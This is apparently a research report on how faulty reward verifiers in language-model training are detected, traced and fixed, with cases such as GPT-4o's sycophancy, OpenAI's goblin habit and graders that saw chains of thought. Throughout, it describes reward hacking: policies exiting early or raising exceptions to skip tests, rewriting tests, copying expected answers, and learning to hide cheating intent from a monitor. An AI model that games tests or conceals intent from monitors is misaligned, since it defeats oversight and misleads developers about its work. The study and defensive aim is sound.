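The formula also assumes that every affected case gives the reviewer an independent chance to recognise the fault. Suppose one reviewer in ten recognises a bias every time and the other nine never do, perhaps because they like the style that the judge scores highly. The average $q$ is still 0.1, but the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer finds an 8% fault in 100 checks drops from 55% to 10%. Asking a second reviewer would raise that chance, but having the first read another thousand outputs would barely change it.

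When a policy learns to exploit an error, the share of answers affected, $p$, rises during training. When $p$ reaches 20%, checking ten random answers gives an 89% chance of finding the fault if $q$, the chance of recognizing it in an affected answer, is 1, but only an 18% chance if $q$ is 0.1. An error that the policy can't exploit stays as rare as it was at the start, so waiting doesn't make it easier to find. Engineers can also look for exploits before training by giving the verifier deliberately odd inputs, which is called fuzzing.

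### Monitors that read transcripts

A language model can read far more of a policy's outputs than a person can, along with the policy's reasoning and the commands it runs. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o this way while training one of its reasoning models on programming tasks. The policy had to make a project's unit tests pass, and GPT-4o looked for signs that it was evading the tests.

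The policy discovered two exploits that spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the harness skip them. The researchers noticed the first exploit at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor flagged the second before they noticed it, though Baker and colleagues think people would have found it soon afterward, because an exploit this common appears even in a small sample. The team fixed the bugs that allowed each exploit after noticing it, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows that its frequency then dropped sharply. Neither account gives the number of steps or days between an exploit's first appearance and its discovery.

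Both exploits got past ordinary test harnesses. The second did so by raising an exception, which is normally a loud failure, but the harness treated it as a signal to skip a test.

The monitor flagged 95% of instances of the two exploits when it could read the policy's reasoning. When it saw only actions and final outputs, it flagged 60% overall and 40% of the early exits. The researchers could calculate these rates because a simple text search could find both exploits once they were known. They have no such check for undiscovered exploits. The monitor also caught some less common exploits, such as a policy recovering the reference solution from compiled files left behind by mistake.

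Policies can also learn to evade a monitor. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues lowered the reward whenever a monitor flagged the policy's reasoning. With enough training, the policy stopped mentioning its intention to cheat but kept cheating. A developer who wants early warning from a monitor therefore has a reason to keep its verdicts out of the reward.

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the exploit is rare. If 0.1% of 100,000 transcripts contain an exploit, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 real cases and 999 clean ones. Someone then has to read all 1,094 flagged transcripts and recognise the exploits.

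Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models on 517 transcripts of programming work, written by an AI agent and checked by three software engineers. Of these, 249 contained no hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare. The score averages accuracy measures for hacked and clean transcripts, so it is not the share of hacks caught. Random guessing on the whole set would score about 50%, more than the model's 45%.

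Models sometimes excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. When they did flag a hack, they named mechanical types, such as edited tests, fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.95. They scored 0 to 0.4 on types that depend on meaning or context, such as the use of leaked information. The low scores show that models often misunderstood these hacks even after flagging them, but the scores don't measure how many hacks the models missed. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

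Comparison also helped in Wang and colleagues' study. They gave an auditing agent the logs of the six hacked runs, with the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but no information about the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, hypothesized what had changed, measured how common the change was, and narrowed down when it began. It flagged all six runs and estimated the onset to within 16 steps in five of them. In the run with the three-part format, its estimate was 82 steps late, though still within the range Wang and colleagues considered plausible. An audit cost about five cents in model fees.

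General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six runs, but their estimates of when the hacking began were less reliable. One placed the start of self-praise in the health run at step 158, about 300 steps too early, and attributed it to longer answers. This may have been a false alarm that happened to occur in a hacked run. Wang and colleagues didn't report testing the detectors on clean runs, so their false alarm rate is unknown. The audits were also retrospective, and an agent that can compare step 50 with step 500 has an advantage over one that has to decide at step 100.

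A simpler monitor read three answers from each of 16 steps, one answer at a time, and missed all three hacked health runs. The small sample probably doesn't explain the misses in the runs with onsets at steps 68 and 91, because the exploits soon became common. More likely, $q$ was close to zero, since a health answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal by itself. It becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way and earlier answers didn't. Giving the monitor the scores as well didn't help.

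Developers can also run an automatic detector on old logs once they know what to look for. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, this is how OpenAI discovered that graders in some earlier runs had seen reasoning they were not meant to see.

### Complaints from users

Users are the last to encounter a verifier's errors, and they see only the model's answers, not the scores that shaped them. With either kind of verifier, they can report anything they see that bothers them, such as code that passes its tests and then fails in use, or the model's habit of praising its own work. They are unlikely to report a false rejection, because they wouldn't notice the absence of an ability the model never acquired. They may also like some of the features that a biased judge rewarded, and so not report them.

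Delay can be harmful by this stage. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day and the Seaquest program began to fail. When nothing called the agent back to repair it, the program achieved 35% of its normal success over the ten days. It achieved 46% when its own checks raised the alarm, and 86% when the agent was called on the day of the change. A model that learned from a faulty verifier would take longer to correct, since a developer might have to repeat part of its training.

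### Which errors come to light sooner?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether people notice errors sooner in deterministic checkers or in learned verifiers. Reward and true performance separated at around step 250 with the program that checked logical rules and at around step 450 with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge. These figures don't show which errors people notice sooner, because the studies used different tasks and models, and both figures mark when the scores diverged, not when anyone noticed.

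A difference of 200 steps between a program and a judge could easily come from the training setup or from chance. In a larger study, *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks, a much later point than the one Wang and colleagues used. Policies that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict that of five others with the same settings, the error averaged 23.5%. Changing the order of the problems could nearly double the time to onset.

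Baker and colleagues come closest to observing when errors are noticed, but report only whether the monitor or the staff noticed first. A fair comparison would plant equally rewarding exploits in a deterministic checker and a learned reward model, train copies of the same policy against each many times with the same settings, and record when reviewers who don't know about the exploits first report them.

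## Tracing an error to its cause and repairing it

After noticing a wrong verdict, an engineer still has to find out why the verifier gave it and how many other verdicts share the cause. With a deterministic checker, this is ordinary debugging. With a learned reward model, the engineer can often identify which feature of an output moved the score, but finding out why the model learned to respond to that feature is much harder.

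### Debugging a checker

The crude answer matcher accepts "12 apples, so the answer is 15" when the correct answer is 12. An engineer would first replay the case with the same reference answer, library versions and settings. If the verdict changed, the cause would probably be in the environment, such as an overloaded machine. Here the verdict stays the same, so the engineer can start shortening the input. With the words deleted, the matcher still accepts "12, 15" but rejects "15, 12", which points to the code that picks the first number.

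The engineer then changes the rule, for example by requiring the response to mark its final answer. They keep the original case as a regression test, which runs whenever anyone changes the checker. The tests should also include correct answers, because otherwise a checker that rejected everything would pass them all.

Tracing an error starts from a known wrong verdict. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how to produce many such verdicts before training. A program generates outputs with known faults and runs two checkers on each, one deliberately buggy and one stricter. Each output that the buggy checker accepts and the stricter one rejects is a case to investigate, already labelled with its kind of fault.

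Ray built such pairs for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that a model writes to make other software do something, such as send an email. The buggy arithmetic checker has the same fault as the matcher above. Ray added one check at a time to each buggy checker and counted the wrong outputs that still passed.

| Checker | Wrong outputs | Accepted at first | Still accepted after each added check, in order |
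|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 120 | 100 | Marked final answer: 28; no contradictory answers: 28; tighter number matching: 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | Tool name: 374; argument values: 187; no extra fields: 124; no duplicate fields: 62; exact format: 0 |
| Python functions | 100 | 55 | No credit for printed text: 26; hidden tests: 0 |

A high false-acceptance rate can have several causes that need separate fixes. Requiring a marked final answer removed most of the maths errors, but 28 wrong answers still passed because the checker matched numbers too loosely. The check for contradictory answers removed none, but it may still be useful, since the marker requirement could already have caught the cases this check was meant for.

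Ray also measured how quickly a search given only the reward can find an exploit. The search drew on a fixed pool of templates and found an exploit in the buggy maths checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. If the queries were independent, each had about a three-in-four chance of succeeding, so exploits were easy to find.

These workloads are small and artificial. Ray planted the bugs, and the strict checkers test for the same kinds of fault that the generator produces, so the zeros in the table don't rule out other faults. Ray didn't train a language model, but a simple learning algorithm that chose among templates reached an average reward of 0.97 with the buggy maths checker, while the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers.

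### The price of strictness

Ray also gave 100 maths answers, 40 of them right, to Math-Verify and to a stricter checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Math-Verify accepted 50 answers and the stricter checker accepted 40. Both accepted every right answer, and the ten that only Math-Verify accepted were wrong by Ray's standard. Those ten gave the correct value in ordinary prose instead of marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on what the designer wants.

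The stricter SymPy checker may reject right answers because it can't parse them. It parsed 76% of the answers, while Math-Verify parsed 90%. All the answers that the SymPy checker failed to parse happened to be wrong, but a policy in training may write right answers in forms that Ray's 40 did not include. A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it also failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show that it can detect the faults.

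A repair can also replace one error with another. For example, Rajan's new tests failed the reference fix. Removing some false acceptances can also make matters worse, as happened when Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right value.

### Finding the feature behind a score

Shrinking the input is less informative with a reward model, because deleting a sentence changes a reply's length, tone and content at once, and the model may respond to any of them. Comparing two replies that differ in only one feature helps more. OpenAI did this with outputs that did and didn't contain creature words.

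*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of replies that differed mainly in length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. To make each pair, a language model rewrote a reply to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Using two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, helps prevent side effects of rewriting from affecting the comparison. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists.

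These comparisons show which feature moves the score, but only if someone has thought to test it.

### Searching the preference data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one reply in a pair contained a list, people had preferred that reply 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a small imbalance compared with how strongly the reward models favoured it. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices in the test pairs and −0.12 with people's. Training may have amplified a slight pattern in the data, or something else, such as the base model, may have contributed.

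Influence functions offer a way to trace an error to individual training pairs. They estimate how the loss on a test case would change if a training pair $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients $\nabla L$ describe how the loss on each case changes with the reward model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight in training would increase the error on the test case. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes how to use these values to find the source of a length bias. An engineer builds a test set that favours concise replies, then looks for training pairs that increase the loss on it.

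$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a model with billions of weights. One approximation saves compute by ignoring $H$ and comparing the gradients directly. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), this approximation was better than fuller estimates at finding helpful training examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, the ones an engineer tracing an error needs. The fuller estimates took a lot of compute even at small scale.

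Either way, the result is a ranked list of suspect training examples, and the engineer still has to retrain the reward model without them to confirm the cause.

### Looking inside the reward model

Some researchers look for the cause in the reward model's internal activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that writes pairs of responses in different formats, finds the features related to format, and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect and correct preferences that rest on unreliable features. Neither method requires retraining the reward model.

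*SAFER* (2025) identified internal features that differed strongly between preferred and rejected replies to safety-related prompts. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety, and the researchers used the relevant features to corrupt or clean the preference data used for training.

Internal features don't come with reliable names, as the use of GPT-4o suggests. *BiasReducer* (2026) deals with this by training particular features to represent attributes such as length, flattery and confidence. This makes them easier to interpret, but somebody has to choose the attributes in advance.

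Suppressing a feature and checking whether the score changes directly tests cause and effect inside the network. This is closer to finding a faulty line of code than searching the training data is, though it doesn't explain why the reward model learned the feature. It also doesn't work for every error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found persistent biases in five strong reward models and divided them into those that a simple linear correction could treat and those it could not.

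### Retraining and testing again

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their reward models by fine-tuning them on new training pairs. To make these, they took existing pairs in which neither reply showed the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these features overcorrected. Each feature was tested on 100 human-labelled pairs, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. The average RewardBench score barely changed, so anyone checking only that benchmark would have missed both the improvements and the overcorrection.

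The nearest equivalent of a regression test for a reward model is to add known failures to its preference data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) generated variants of training replies, kept those that the reward model ranked wrongly, added them with correct labels and trained a new reward model from scratch. Unlike changing a rule, adding a pair doesn't guarantee that the model will rank even that pair correctly. An engineer should also keep some failures out of training to test the new model on, because it may have only memorised the ones it was trained on. Gupta and Joshi report that when Li and colleagues hardened an LLM judge, its false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42 on average, but a fresh search still found new failures.

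A repair that works on the score can still have unwanted effects on the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the result. With the largest penalty, replies averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. But the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed in the runs without the penalty. One likely reason is that leaving out expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten a reply. The penalty was a simple formula that anyone could read and remove, but reading it would not have revealed these effects.

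Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter replies, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. GRPO compares only replies to the same prompt, so the bias within prompts is the one that would affect training.

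Testing a repaired reward on a fixed set of outputs cannot rule out such problems. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on the same test set, even if the testers know the true quality of every output. The three cases in the proof differ only in the policy that training starts from, and the proof also covers rewards calculated by programs. To tell the outcomes apart, an engineer has to optimise a policy against the reward before and after the repair, then compare the outputs for both quality and other biases. Sampling many replies and keeping the one with the highest score takes less compute than a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none had reported enough of this evidence to establish a clean repair.

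### Repairing the verifier does not repair the policy

Fixing a verifier stops the wrong rewards, but the policy keeps whatever it learned from them. Further training may suppress the exploit, as it did after OpenAI's bug fixes, but only if the policy still gives some correct answers for the fixed verifier to reward.

If an engineer corrected Egashira and colleagues' verifier after the "python" trigger had cut accuracy to 0.6%, and training continued with 16 answers per question, all 16 would be wrong for about 91% of questions (0.994¹⁶, assuming that answers are independent). The model would learn nothing from those questions under GRPO. Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread would probably be better, if the engineer can tell when that was.

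Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with an oracle on some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the oracle every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. The faulty verifier was still rewarding the trigger on the other steps, so a complete repair might work better.

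*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a hack tied to a form of answer spreads beyond the training set, but a hack tied to one particular answer does not. A policy that has learned to write "Thought process:" may therefore do harm on any question, while one that has learned a single wrong entry in an answer key should do little harm elsewhere.

### Inherited hacking

A policy can pass an exploit on to another model if developers use its outputs as training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can change both its solution file and the file containing the test. A separate program checks whether it has solved the original puzzle.

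The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the 15,599 solutions, then trained them by reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward. None of the six had learned to hack when trained by reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. After it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B did, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

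The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed moderately well with human labels. Qwen cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests into its code, so making the original test file read-only would not have removed the behaviour.

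Khalifa and colleagues left the harness flawed throughout reinforcement learning, so they did not test the effect of repairing it. But when they removed the hacked solutions from the data before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate stayed near zero even though the loophole was still open. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also helped, and the largest penalty cut the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

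A developer who repairs a verifier should also recheck any saved outputs that the old version approved. Rajan's audit of SWE-agent-LM's training data suggests that this matters in practice, since flawed tests had accepted dozens of wrong fixes, although a wrong fix is not necessarily a deliberate hack.

### Where tracing differs from noticing

The answer matcher's approval of "12 apples, so the answer is 15" and an LLM judge's approval of "Thought process:" are equally silent, but the matcher's error is easier to trace and repair once someone has found it. An engineer can read the matcher's rule, work out which other responses it affects, and rerun the corrected matcher on saved answers to count how many rewards were wrong. The engineer can also rescore saved answers after retraining a judge or reward model, but many scores may change for reasons unrelated to the repair, which can make it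 hard to tell which changes are corrections.

The claim that code fails loudly combines two advantages, since a crash reveals an error and gives the engineer a place to start looking for its cause. When a program silently accepts a wrong answer, the error is no easier to notice than a learned reward model's, but its cause is still easier to trace. This advantage is smaller when the fault is an omission. If a test suite accepts a bad patch because it lacks a test, there is no faulty line to find, and the engineer has to work out which input nobody thought to check.

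## Documented cases and how long each error lasted

Developers seldom publish the history of a faulty reward, and those who do often leave out when the fault began. Eight cases have enough dates to compare. In five of them, the fault affected rewards used in training. The other three are public benchmarks, whose tests and answer keys work much like the deterministic checkers used in training.

### A reward with the wrong sign

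The earliest case was also one of the shortest. In the experiments behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a policy trained against a reward model built from human ratings. The policy's reward combined the reward model's score $r$ with a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, measured by KL divergence:

$$R = r - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the policy would then gain by drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals seem to have cancelled out for that term. In effect, the policy maximised

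$$R = -r - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The policy therefore wrote fluent text that got the lowest possible scores from the reward model. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

The fault was in ordinary code and raised no exception, but its effect was so loud that anyone who read a single output would have noticed. It still lasted for the whole run because the researchers, who could have stopped the training, were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest that labellers should be able to stop a run that is going wrong, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the production line.

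The same project had a quieter problem in the preference data for its policies that summarised Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the most heavily trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The policy had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the posts 71% of the time and from the articles 98% of the time. The researchers think labellers may have relied on a quick check for copied text, and admit that they failed to detect and penalise this.

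Copying is less clearly an error than explicit text. Nobody had told the labellers to penalize copying, and the copied summaries were usually accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news). A reader who saw only one copied summary would have had little reason to suspect the reward.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began returning users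 to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had not rated the new replies written during training, so a learned model presumably predicted the ratings, although OpenAI does not describe how this worked. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable replies.

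OpenAI recognised the problem three days after the release began. The reward had started to favour sycophancy earlier, during training, but OpenAI does not give the date. The resulting model then passed several checks. Its scores on OpenAI's own test sets generally looked good, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. This was the first sign of the problem, but they had no measurement to back it up. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update.

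The A/B test was a weak check on this reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users tend to approve of flattery, a policy trained on their approval should also do well in a test that measures it.

OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because it still had the previous model. The rollback replaced the policy, but OpenAI does not say whether it also changed the reward. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

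### The goblins

OpenAI took months to explain a much narrower habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), staff first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after GPT-5.1's release, though it may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few of the creatures asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

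With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others.

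OpenAI then used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This explained the habit in Nerdy replies but not elsewhere, since OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Tracking creature words over the course of training showed that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from one setting to the other. Reusing model outputs as training data may have strengthened it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the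 frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI does not say what kind of grader gave the reward. A fixed rule could hardly judge whether a reply is playful, so a reward model or an LLM judge seems likely. Without confirmation, the case is not firm evidence about learned verifiers. OpenAI also does not explain why the grader favoured creatures, but it traced the habit to one reward among several, so it could remove that reward.

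OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which shows that a policy can keep a behavior after the reward for it is removed.

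OpenAI found the cause between three and six months after the first clear sighting. That delay is a poor measure of how hard the cause was to find, because the comparison clearly identified the reward as soon as OpenAI ran it. Much of the delay probably occurred because the habit seemed harmless. One goblin in a reply is unremarkable, and the problem became apparent only from how often goblins appeared across many replies.

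### Rewards that could see the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid rewarding or penalising its content, because a model may learn to hide an intention instead of giving it up, as happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment. But both companies accidentally exposed chains of thought to the systems that compute rewards.

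On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the code that calculated rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The disclosure appeared in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk assessment of the model. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the error must have begun before then. In describing the error, Anthropic does not say when it began or how it was discovered.

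This kind of fault need not cause a crash, because a grader that expects text can process extra text normally. Some of the graders were preference models, which the reasoning could have influenced, but exposure to it may have made no difference to others. For example, a program that checks only whether a spreadsheet cell holds the right number would give the same reward with or without the reasoning. The 8% is therefore an upper bound on the share of episodes in which the reasoning affected the reward, and the actual share may be much smaller.

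Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons, but thinks it may have made the model better at reasoning without showing it or at keeping secrets. In one of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a side task without revealing it. In attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not attribute the rise to the error, and the comparison cannot show whether the error contributed, because Mythos Preview was also more capable in general.

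Before training, Anthropic reviewed its tasks for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and caught numerous faults. But this kind of review can miss a grader that receives text it should never see, because the task's reward may still match its instructions. Reading a random sample of the graders' inputs would have helped, since a fault in 8% of episodes turns up quickly if the reader knows to look for it. An automatic check that halts training when a grader's input contains a chain of thought would also have helped.

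OpenAI used the automatic scan of old training runs mentioned earlier to find that language models acting as graders had seen the chain of thought by mistake in some of the training for recent models. It had disclosed this by 8 May 2026, according to a copy of its announcement on traeai. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. It is unclear when the fault began.

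OpenAI checked for damage and found that seeing the model's reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well the model's reasoning reveals its behaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure did not change. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

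The reviewer at Redwood Research thought this evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the disclosure. The remaining concern is a rare effect that neither method would detect. For example, if the policy mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader lowered the score only in those, the policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the average scores and the monitoring measure hardly changed. The reviewer considered suppression of this general kind plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%. If it happened, the fault would have removed evidence that might have led someone to notice a problem with the model.

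Both companies' errors were faults in how the surrounding system passed information to graders, not cases of a learned model giving a bad score to a normal input. Neither error appears to have raised an alarm at the time. They are stronger evidence against the claim that code fails loudly than a planted bug would be, because they went unnoticed in the training of models that the companies released.

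### SWE-bench and its replacement

Errors in a benchmark distort the measurement of finished models but don't directly train anyone's policy. Benchmarks are still relevant because, like training on code or mathematics, they use a problem, a set of tests or a reference answer, and a program that returns a verdict. Their publishers also tend to date releases and corrections. The main difference is that training a policy probes a checker's weaknesses more persistently than anything probes a benchmark's.

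SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues that Rajan audited for false acceptances, had already been through a careful review. OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems from the original 2023 SWE-bench, with three engineers examining each problem independently. In August 2024, OpenAI published the 500 problems that passed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported a second review, which covered the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI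 did not audit the 362 problems outside this review.

One problem asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so many valid solutions failed with an import error. The error message names the missing function, but the harness counts the error as an ordinary failed attempt, and anyone who sees only the score will think the model could not solve the problem.

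Slowing progress prompted the audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so leading models were already close to the limit.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. This suggested that GPT-5.2 had seen material about the fix during training. Passing a test with a hidden requirement can therefore reveal a leak that would go unnoticed if the test were fair.

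OpenAI audited the benchmark about 18 months after its release. Some users may have noticed individual flaws earlier, and flawed tests inherited from the original SWE-bench would be older than the benchmark itself. Three experts had originally checked each problem for exactly these kinds of flaw. The auditors probably had an advantage because they could start from problems that a capable model kept failing.

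In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Later that year it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them broken. A separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

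Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that they accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The two reviews differed most on these false acceptances. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the flawed tasks had been in use for at least that long. A high score can be a warning. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, possibly because the tests are weak, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the solution. However, nobody could calculate this until the audit estimated the share of broken tasks.

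### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. Models submit their answers as short Python functions. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed the main set of 300 problems on 28 February 2025 and an especially hard set of 50 on 30 June 2025.

Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed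 ones, together 42% of the original 350.

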